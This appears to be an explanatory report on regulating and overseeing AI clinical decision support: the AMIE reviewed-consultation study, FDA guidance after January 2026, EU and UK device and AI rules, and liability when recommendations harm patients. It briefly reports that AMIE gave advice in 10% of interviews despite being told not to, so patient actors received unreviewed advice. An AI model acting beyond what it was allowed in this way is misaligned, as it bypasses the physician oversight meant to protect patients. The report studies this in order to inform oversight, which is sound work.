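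The study used 60 scenarios with patient actors. AMIE, early-career physicians, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants all worked through them under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians didn't know who had done each interview. They accepted AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 cases. After review, AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the other group. Treatment planning was much harder. AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of the recommended next steps, and the other groups' covered 33 to 34%.

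The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They improved the early-career physicians' lists in 12 cases and the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' in 10. Review probably helps less when the draft is already better than what the reviewer would have written. These reviewers also had no contact with the patient before deciding, so they had no information about the case beyond what AMIE had.

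AMIE was not supposed to give advice but did so in 10% of its interviews, so some of the actors heard advice that no physician had reviewed. Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. If a consultation takes ten minutes, a review would take six, and 200 reviews would take 20 hours. The researchers, most of them at Google, acknowledge that the set-up doesn't match existing practice and probably understates how well clinicians perform.

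Google has since tested AMIE with real patients, at first under much closer supervision. Google Research reports that in a study at an urgent care clinic, a physician watched each patient's chat with AMIE over a live video call, ready to step in. This is safer than reading a transcript later, but it saves no physician time. Google has also launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care.

### Can required review harm patients?

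Review can harm patients if it delays or blocks good changes. Utah's AI office cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, and that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. New patients there may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The office also argues that in ordinary review, a covering doctor often approves a queue of refills after only a brief look, though it admits good national data are scarce. On this view, critics are comparing the software with careful review by a doctor, which many patients would not get anyway.

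Reviewers also reject good recommendations. Suppose software recommends 1,000 treatment changes, 950 of them right, and reviewers reject 30 of the 50 wrong ones but also 95 of the right ones. Review then does more good than harm only if making a wrong change hurts a patient more than about three times as much as missing a right one. Delays caused by review would raise that threshold.

Review itself causes only a small part of the harm from delay. The 125,000 deaths include people who forget their tablets, can't afford them or stop because of side effects, and faster approval helps few of them. Patients mostly wait for appointments, and an available reviewer can read a prepared request in minutes. Pharmacists in Utah can already supply an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's approval, so patients needn't run out while waiting. The AI office accepts that missing information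 matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic mainly treats.

Waiting for human review is reasonable for most changes to long-term treatment. A patient who has spent six weeks on an antidepressant that isn't working loses little by waiting two more days for a doctor to ask why. Waiting is harder to justify when no reviewer is available or when a delay of hours matters, as in sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends placing human review before high-consequence or irreversible actions, which would let easily reversed ones go ahead and be checked afterwards. For changes that need review first, a clinic could set a deadline of, say, two working days, after which an unanswered recommendation passes to another clinician instead of taking effect automatically.

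## When is the software regulated as a medical device, and what must its maker show?

Before a company can sell software that counts as a medical device, it usually has to show a regulator or an independent assessor that the software is safe and works. In the United States, a lot of software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a device if the clinicians can check the reasons for its advice. The European Union has no such exemption, so much of the same software needs approval there.

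### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software isn't a medical device if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or signals or patterns from sensors and similar systems.
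2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

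The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance for developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA applies the criteria to each function separately, so one product can have exempt and regulated parts. Software that advises patients or their families doesn't qualify for the exemption. The health secretary can also order an exempt function back under regulation if its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

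The first criterion depends partly on how frequent the measurements are. One glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA gives no exact cut-off, but in one of its examples it treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern. Daily readings seem to meet the criterion. The FDA regulates software that uses daily readings from a wearable to predict heart failure admissions, but only because that software fails the third and fourth criteria, and readers can assume that an example meets any criterion the FDA doesn't mention.

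### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. It then made one minor correction, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, and reissued the guidance on 29 January. The guidance isn't legally binding, but developers can use it to see which rules the agency intends to enforce.

The biggest change concerns software that makes a single recommendation. The 2022 version required a list of options. The FDA still considers a single specific treatment output to fail the third criterion, which makes the software legally a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays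 and previous antibiotics.

The law firm summary *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (Cooley, 2026) describes such software as potentially "non-device". That isn't quite right, because the software is still a device, but one for which the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements. The difference matters because the FDA can withdraw this discretion, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

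Covington, a law firm, notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency doesn't explain how to judge whether only one option is clinically appropriate. A patient whose first antidepressant has failed usually has several reasonable options, so the new policy probably doesn't cover software that names a single replacement. Software that gives a ranked list of drugs can meet the third criterion without the new policy.

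The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. Its 2022 guidance had brought several of them under review, including software that predicts sepsis or stroke, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The new version allows some without review, such as a score for future cardiovascular events based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would need review if it also used genetic data with no established relevance, or if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

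### Urgent decisions

The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a device because a clinician who has to act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it comes with a full explanation of its advice.

The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion, and the new version deals with it mainly under the fourth. This changes very little, because software must meet all four criteria to escape regulation, and the FDA still considers urgency and the level of automation under the fourth. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), however, interprets the move as letting more software escape regulation.

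The cutoff for urgency is less clear. The FDA treats a prediction for the next 24 hours as time-critical, but it treats predicting heart failure admissions the same way without giving any period, so a developer can't tell whether a warning three weeks ahead would also count. The alerts in PROMPT-HF, which listed the recommended drugs for a heart failure patient, are much closer to the FDA's examples of exempt software.

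### What a clinician must be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the information it needs, with instructions on how to obtain it and how good it has to be
- a plain-language summary of how the developers built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies
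- the facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, and any that are missing or unexpected.

Developers can use other methods if these also let clinicians review the basis for the advice. The new version puts more emphasis on avoiding information overload and lets developers describe their general approach in less detail.

The requirement to show missing information could be especially useful. In the Swedish trial with depressed adolescents, five of the six non-responders whom the algorithm missed had skipped at least one rating. A therapist who saw "no answer in week two" beside a favourable prediction would have had a reason to doubt it. But the software can only report gaps in information it was designed to collect. Software that doesn't record skipped tablets, for example, won't show that this information is missing.

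The FDA justifies this criterion partly by citing automation bias. Cooley objects that the agency supports its concern with only one article, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. That is weak evidence, but the later experiments with X-rays, written cases and antidepressants show that wrong advice misleads clinicians. They provide much less support for the FDA's claim that automation bias is worse in urgent situations, because they didn't compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones.

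Those experiments also show a weakness in the criterion, because clinicians may not check the explanations they are given. In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. The FDA says only that developers may in some cases need to test whether clinicians can use the information.

### Three products under the American rules

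The table applies the criteria to three kinds of software. These are interpretations, and the FDA could disagree with any of them.

| Criterion | Guideline prompt for blood pressure | Machine-learning warning of therapy failure | Insulin-dose adviser that reads a glucose sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met with ordinary clinic readings | Probably met | Not met |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met for symptom scores, uncertain for login times | Not met |
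| 3. Recommends without directing | Met with a list of options, uncertain with only one | Uncertain | Not met if it gives one dose or advises the patient |
| 4. Clinician can review the basis | Met if it shows the guideline and how the patient fits it | Uncertain, and not met if it shows only a colour | Not met if the dose is needed at once |
| Likely result | Exempt | Uncertain | Regulated |

The blood pressure prompt is the easiest to classify, because the FDA lists software that matches patients to high blood pressure guidelines among its exempt examples. Some uncertainty remains because of how the prompt presents its advice. In the Boston trial, the doctor saw an order for a specific drug and dose already ticked. Raising the dose of lisinopril and adding a second drug are both often reasonable, so raising the dose may not be the only appropriate option. A developer could avoid the problem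 by showing both options.

The warning of therapy failure is the hardest to classify. If an American clinic used a tool like Karolinska's, the tool would probably meet the first criterion, because questionnaire answers aren't sensor signals. The second criterion requires that accepted sources support each input's relevance to patient care. That is easy to show for symptom scores but not for the milliseconds a patient took to fill in a form. Since a simple regression on symptom scores, age and sex was nearly as accurate, the developers might do better to drop the unusual inputs.

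Under the third criterion, a forecast of treatment failure resembles the cardiovascular risk score that the FDA allows, and therapists usually have weeks to respond. But the Karolinska tool's dark red rating comes with instructions to phone the patient and adapt the treatment, which might count as directing the therapist. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* advises assuming that device rules apply to overdose risk scores unless the scores are transparent, reviewable and non-directive. The same assumption makes sense for forecasts of treatment failure.

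The therapists' credentials could also be a problem. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone who is licensed, registered or certified, which includes psychologists and clinical social workers. Many of the therapists in the Karolinska trial were students or trainees. It isn't clear whether a tool for unlicensed trainees would qualify if a licensed supervisor was responsible for their work.

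The fourth criterion may be the hardest for machine learning to meet. In one FDA example, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. The software counts as a device because the clinician can't see enough about the inputs, the training data or the variables that influenced the advice. A therapy warning that showed only a red light would fail for the same reason. One that read "the score has barely changed since week one, and similar patients usually improve by six points" would have a much better chance of meeting the criterion.

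Another FDA example, similar to AID-ME, is software that ranks depression treatments using results from a database of clinical studies. The FDA counts it as a device because clinicians can't read the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. AID-ME's neural network was trained on combined data from 21 studies, so it may not be possible to say which of them produced a particular ranking.

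More generally, it is unclear when software that predicts a treatment's effect is regulated. Cooley lists software that predicts a patient's response to an intervention among the functions the FDA regulates. Yet the FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that identifies which class of allergy drug is likely to be most effective for a patient. The FDA may exempt this program because the drugs are sold without a prescription and a wrong choice could do less harm, but it doesn't give that reason.

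The insulin adviser is clearly a device because repeated glucose readings are a pattern, and explaining its recommendations better wouldn't change this. In 2018, the FDA authorised a product of this kind, DreaMed Advisor Pro, which uses sensor data to recommend insulin pump settings to clinicians. A program that looked only at occasional laboratory results and listed next steps for a patient with pre-diabetes could be exempt.

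Language models are harder to classify than any of these. The new guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might describe. Covington notes that the guidance leaves open how the FDA will treat chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated prescription renewals. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that language models fail the fourth criterion, because the real basis for an answer is a long series of word probabilities that no clinician can inspect. The model can write an explanation, but it generates that explanation the same way, and may cite a real study that doesn't support the claim.

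This is a strong argument against treating a model's explanation as an account of how it reached its answer, but it is weaker as a reading of the law. A doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline without knowing how the software found it, just as they can check a colleague's suggestion. If that kind of check is enough, a tool like AI Consult might qualify if it quoted the right passage and showed which facts about the patient it had used. The doctor would still have to read the passage, and the developers would need evidence that the citations were usually right.

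### Routes to market in the United States

The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices mostly need no review before sale. For the others, there are three main routes:

- **510(k) clearance.** The maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called a predicate. Differences in technology mustn't raise new kinds of safety questions. Most AI devices take this route, usually without a randomised trial.
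- **De Novo classification.** This is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no predicate. The FDA sets rules for the new type of device, which can then serve as a predicate for later products.
- **Premarket approval.** This is for Class III, the highest-risk devices. The maker has to provide scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective, usually including clinical studies.

DreaMed Advisor Pro went through De Novo classification. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* that the FDA has also placed this type of heart software in Class II, with rules that future products must follow. If the FDA decided that software that warns of therapy failure was a device, and there was no suitable predicate, its maker would probably need a De Novo classification too.

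Makers of mental health software have less guidance on what evidence to collect. FDA planning documents for fiscal 2026 listed advice on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments as "under construction". That advice would cover software that delivers therapy and might not apply to a tool that only warns a therapist.

#### Planned changes

A maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid some of these reviews by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application. In the plan, the maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

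Suppose the maker of a therapy warning wants to retrain it every year on recent patients. The plan might require a balanced accuracy of at least 74% on 500 new patients before each release. If treatment fails for half of them, the measured balanced accuracy would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The test would therefore catch a serious mistake, but a version two points worse than the old one could easily pass. A plan like this wouldn't cover turning the warning into a tool that chooses drugs, because that is a new use.

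#### The withdrawn guidance on clinical evaluation

On 7 January 2026, the day after revising its decision support guidance, the FDA withdrew another document, *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation*. It dated from 2017 and came from an international group of regulators. Chen (2026), in *SaMD Clinical Evaluation*, sets out the three kinds of evidence in that framework. For a warning of therapy failure, they would be:

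1. Valid clinical association: early lack of improvement really does predict a poor final result.
2. Analytical validation: the software calculates its prediction correctly from the data it receives.
3. Clinical performance: the predictions are accurate in the patients and clinics for which the maker sells it.

A newsletter by techinhsr, *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered*, criticises the agency for removing the document without public comment or a replacement. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* plays down the removal, because the document had never changed what the FDA required of makers. The FDA seems not to have abandoned the framework completely, since the decision support guidance it reissued three weeks later still lists the document among existing policies and links to the international group's copy.

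None of the three kinds of evidence shows that patients do better when clinicians use the software. A maker could provide all three for a tool like the one in the Berkshire trial, which had no overall effect on symptoms.

#### Plans for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market yet uses it in a regulated way. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the proposed way of judging risk, which uses two scales. The first runs from software that gives information, through software that directs or takes actions, to fully autonomous software. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. Using both avoids a weakness of Liu and Liu's levels of autonomy, which don't measure how dangerous an action is.

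The FDA is also considering a process modelled on how doctors qualify. A maker would first put its device through standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm the results, for example by testing the device with actors playing patients, running it in silent mode for a period or conducting a prospective study. After launch, clinicians might review samples of the device's answers.

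The agency might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for this monitoring, but Lenz notes that it has suggested this before and been reluctant to do it in practice. The arrangement would also depend on someone acting on the results, which is far from certain because published studies rarely describe any oversight after launch.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that these ideas don't propose a change of policy. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft formal guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027 and to finish its general guidance on AI devices, which it published as a draft in January 2025.

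### The European Union

Under European law, whether software is a medical device depends first on the purpose its maker intends. Software that processes data about individual patients for a medical purpose is generally a device, even if a clinician can check everything it recommends. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* cites *SNITEM and Philips France*, in which a European court confirmed that software can be a device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software.

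Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

Read literally, the rule could put much software in the higher classes. A blood pressure prompt would probably be in Class IIa, but raising the dose of some drugs in a patient with failing kidneys can cause serious harm, which would point to Class IIb. A therapy warning might also start in Class IIa, though an assessor could worry that the software would wrongly rate a suicidal patient green. Because too much insulin can kill, an insulin adviser would almost certainly be in Class IIb or III.

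A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government, must assess products in Class IIa or higher before they are sold. Hospitals that build software for their own use can avoid this assessment under certain conditions, including that they don't supply it to other organisations and that no suitable product is on the market. This exemption could matter for tools like Karolinska's, which began in a single clinic.

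Every maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation under Article 61 of the regulation. The maker states what the device is supposed to achieve, gathers the relevant evidence, judges its quality and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The evidence can come from the maker's own studies, published research or data on an equivalent device, and the maker must update the evaluation after launch. A new clinical study is normally compulsory only for Class III and implantable devices, and better management of a patient counts as a benefit under the regulation. A Class IIa warning system could therefore reach the market with good evidence of its accuracy but no trial of whether it improves patients' health.

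#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. Most machine-learning software for treatment decisions would therefore be high-risk. A simple system whose rules people wrote entirely by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. The maker has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

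- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system provides recommendations for human decisions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
- stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law, but being aware of the bias may not help much. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had been taught to evaluate a model's answers, and wrong advice still misled many of them. Article 14 would do more for patients if assessors asked makers to show that typical users catch errors deliberately inserted into the software's advice, a test the Act doesn't explicitly require.

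As in the United States, makers can plan some updates in advance. Under the Act, changes that the maker described at the first assessment don't require a new one. It is often less clear when other changes to a learning system require a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies this as one of two unsettled questions. The other is when decision support becomes a device. Legally, that depends on whether the software informs a decision or drives it, and on what the maker intends. But software that a maker intends only to inform may in practice determine the treatment, if busy clinicians nearly always agree with it.

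The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported these dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

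The duties might never apply directly to most devices, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where its detailed high-risk requirements wouldn't apply automatically. The Commission could add similar requirements to device law later. The proposal would also change Rule 11, which could put some low-risk software in a lower class. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it can take effect.

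Supporters of the move want to spare makers from proving similar things under two laws. Their complaint is fair, since both laws cover risk management, record-keeping and monitoring. But device law has nothing on automation bias as specific as Article 14, so that article's duty on automation bias would be worth copying into device law if the move goes ahead.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older European rules. Under these regulations, much standalone software is in Class I, so its maker can declare that it meets the requirements without an outside assessment. Software that gives therapy warnings could therefore need a notified body's approval in the EU but only its maker's declaration in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

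The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has proposed moving more software into higher classes, which would bring Britain closer to the EU, and to keep accepting devices with European approval indefinitely. Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. The MHRA is testing how to regulate AI products through a programme called the AI Airlock, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care.

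### Barriers removed, or advice left untested?

The best argument for the American changes is about the old requirement for a list of options. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) describes critics' complaint that developers had to invent choices even when guidelines pointed to one best treatment. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) adds that clinicians don't think in padded lists. The study by Spitzer and colleagues gives this view some experimental support. Radiologists followed wrong advice much more often when it came as a ranked list than as a single diagnosis. The lists differed in other ways too, but the result gives no reason to think that requiring a list makes patients safer.

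Supporters of less regulation also argue that regulation keeps useful tools from people who have trouble seeing a doctor. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, points to a primary care shortage affecting more than 40 million people in rural America. The Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* claim that AI tools could cut clinicians' burnout by 30% and diagnostic errors by 20%. These figures come from pilot studies, and the foundation is campaigning for less regulation. Most trials of software that recommends changing a treatment have found smaller benefits for patients, or no detectable benefit.

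Critics worry about who checks the advice, because a developer decides for itself whether its software meets the four criteria and doesn't have to show the FDA any evidence first. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies and welcome much of the new guidance, still ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patients' safety, because risk scores can be dangerous if nobody has validated them properly. Goodman and Morgan (2026), of the University of Maryland, argue in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* that research has to keep pace with the use of these tools.

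According to *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, NarxCare, a commercial score for the risk of opioid misuse, reached clinics without premarket review, and there are growing reports of patients being refused pain treatment because of their scores. This happened before 2026. The paper also suggests that clinicians may not be able to review the basis for the score. If so, NarxCare never met the fourth criterion, and the problem is that the FDA didn't enforce the rules it had then.

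Commentators disagree about how much has changed. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* calls the new approach a significant relaxation, while Covington sees no fundamental shift towards deregulation. Covington's view seems more accurate for the software in this article, because guideline prompts were already mostly exempt, and sepsis alerts and sensor-based insulin advisers are still devices. The main change is for risk scores and single recommendations used in non-urgent decisions, including many warnings that a treatment is failing.

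Premarket review also offers less protection than its critics and supporters tend to assume. Almost none of the AI devices that American regulators had cleared by December 2025 had been evaluated on patient outcomes. Bringing more software under the same process would add worthwhile checks on accuracy, labelling and quality control, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether patients get better.

Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has proposed a separate system for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves, which he thinks should be regulated, but differently from commercial devices. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that three experts supported the idea. A smaller step would be to require developers of exempt software to publish the test results that the FDA already recommends giving to clinicians. This would take little work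 if the results exist, and outside researchers could look for problems like those in Epic's first sepsis model before hundreds of hospitals installed the software.

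## Who is accountable when a recommendation causes harm?

A clinician who approves a harmful recommendation is usually the easiest party to sue. Patients can also claim against the clinic and the software's maker, but those claims tend to be harder to prove. The European Union is about to make claims against makers easier, while the United States is about to stop requiring some of the information that clinics could use to check their software.

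### One injury and three defendants

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman with weak kidneys takes 10 mg of lisinopril, but her blood pressure is still too high. The software recommends 20 mg and her doctor approves it. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, and hers was already dangerously high. The software had used a normal result from five months earlier because the new one was in a scanned hospital letter that it couldn't read. Two weeks later she has a cardiac arrest that leaves her with brain damage.

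The law differs between countries and between American states, but she would generally have to prove something like this:

| Defendant | What she has to prove | Facts that would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A competent doctor would not have approved the dose, and approving it caused the injury | The hospital letter was in her record, and the last blood test on the screen was five months old |
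| Clinic | An employee was negligent, or the clinic itself chose, set up or supervised the software carelessly | Staff had complained that the software missed scanned results, and nobody acted |
| Maker | The software was defective or came with inadequate warnings, and this caused the injury | The screen said "potassium normal" without giving a date |

Doctors who use the software are still held to the usual standard of care. Following its advice doesn't excuse a careless decision, but a reasonable decision isn't negligent just because the software turned out to be wrong.

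Proving that a mistake caused an injury can be harder than proving the mistake. Courts usually ask whether the injury would more likely than not have been avoided without the mistake. Suppose 4 in 100 similar patients have a cardiac arrest on the old dose and 10 in 100 on the new one. About six of those ten arrests are due to the change, so a patient who had an arrest after the change would probably succeed on this point. If the figure on the new dose were 6 in 100, only about two of the six would be due to the change, and the patient might well lose even if the doctor had been careless.

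In the United States, claims against makers face further obstacles. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, which matters because product liability often doesn't require proof of carelessness. A maker may also argue that its duty was to warn the doctor, who was then responsible for protecting the patient. And in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval. Makers of devices with 510(k) clearance get much less of this protection and makers of exempt software get none, so avoiding FDA review can leave a company more exposed in court.

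No published court decision appears to have settled who is liable when a clinician follows an AI system's treatment advice. The closest cases involve ordinary software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a family's claim against a vendor of electronic health records. The family argued that the design of an ordering screen delayed a patient's oxygen monitoring after surgery, causing brain damage. The case suggests that a doctor's involvement doesn't automatically protect the software's maker from liability.

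A contract between a vendor and a clinic may decide which of them pays for harm to a patient, though it doesn't normally stop the patient from suing the vendor. According to an opinion piece published by KevinMD (2026), vendors disclaim responsibility for their software's output, and most assign ownership of it to the user.

### When the clinician rejects sound advice

Suppose instead that the patient's potassium is normal and the software correctly recommends 20 mg. The doctor leaves the dose at 10 mg, and a year later the patient has a stroke.

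Suppose software recommends raising a patient's dose, her doctor decides against it, and she has a stroke. To win a lawsuit against the doctor, she would have to prove that a competent doctor would have raised the dose, and the software's advice alone doesn't prove that. She would also have to prove that the higher dose would have prevented the stroke. If 5 in 100 similar patients have a stroke on the old dose and 4 in 100 on the higher one, there is only about a 20% chance that the doctor's decision caused hers. Some American states allow a claim for the lost chance of a better outcome, but many courts would reject her case.

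A doctor who changes a treatment may face more legal risk than one who leaves it alone, even when the change is the better decision. Fear of being sued could therefore add to therapeutic inertia.

### What mock jurors think

The software could change this by leaving written proof that the doctor received advice and rejected it. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that such proof would matter.

Tobia and colleagues (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system advised a physician on treatment and the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated whether most physicians, or a reasonable physician, could have made the same decision. According to Medical Xpress (2021), they gave the physician credit both for providing standard care and for following the advice.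 Physicians who accepted standard advice were therefore judged more favorably than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected nonstandard advice were not judged more favorably than those who accepted it, apparently because the credit for providing standard care was offset by the lack of credit for following the AI.

If the study's results apply, jurors would be fairly sympathetic to a doctor who approved a standard 20 mg dose of lisinopril and less sympathetic to one who refused it. But Alexander Stremitzer, one of the researchers, says in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that liability also depends on expert testimony and on how jurors interact at trial. The study also can't show whether physicians who receive AI advice are safer from liability than those who don't.

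A newer experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 according to Penn State, tested how jurors react to the way a doctor uses the software. In the hypothetical malpractice case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, once alone and once with the AI's result, than if the radiologist had read it only once. In an earlier experiment by the same team, mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist when the AI had made the same mistake.

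A clinic could copy the double reading by having clinicians write down their own plan before they see the software's. That might protect them in court and make them less likely to accept bad advice, though the study tested neither effect for treatment decisions.

These findings give clinicians a reason to follow advice they doubt. Many jurors will sympathise with a clinician who follows bad advice, but if a clinician wrongly rejects advice, the software's warning becomes evidence against them. The incentive may be weaker for treatment choices than for scans, because an expert who re-examines a scan can plainly see a missed bleed, whereas experts can reasonably disagree about a dose.

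### The new European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985. Member states must apply it to products that makers sell or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software already in use stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

The directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI and software that runs on the maker's own servers. It excludes free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use can count as the manufacturer, which matters for systems like Karolinska's.

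A patient has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so the directive could apply to software used in psychotherapy. Several other provisions would help the woman in the lisinopril case:

- **Evidence.** If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't, the court must presume that the software was defective, although the maker can try to rebut this.
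- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely.
- **Updates.** A maker usually escapes liability for a defect that arose after sale, but not if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, that was under its control.
- **Shared fault.** The maker can't pay her less because the doctor also made a mistake. It may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or clinic afterwards.

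The last provision matters most for clinical decision support because it prevents a maker from reducing what it owes the patient by pointing out that a doctor approved the dose.

It is less clear how courts will treat predictions that are wrong only because no predictor is perfect. If software that warns of therapy failure misses a quarter of failures, and its maker has disclosed this, one missed patient doesn't show that the software is defective. The potassium error is different, because people can reasonably expect software not to present an old result as a current one.

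The directive also leaves claims against clinicians to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in using AI had caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

### American duties on clinics and record vendors

Two sets of federal rules deal with decision support more directly than malpractice law does. One is still in force, and the government has decided to repeal most of the other.

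The first is an anti-discrimination rule from 2024, section 92.210 of the regulations under the Affordable Care Act. It bars clinics that receive federal money from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that even a flowchart for sorting patients by urgency counts as such a tool. Clinics must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The Karolinska tool uses age and sex, so an American clinic with a similar tool would have this duty.

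A court has struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, according to the federal health department (HHS, 2026). Most of the duty concerning decision tools therefore remains in place.

Another change may weaken Section 92.210. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a new rule under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, a practice's unequal effect on different groups, to establish discrimination under that law. Suppose a tool that warns when therapy is failing doesn't use race but misses twice as many failures among Black patients as among white ones. Section 92.210 still prohibits discrimination, but it is now less clear whether that gap would be enough to prove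 it.

The second set of rules covers the companies that sell electronic health records. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified records have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Vendors have also had to manage the tool's risks. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a rule, HTI-5, that removes both requirements from 28 December.

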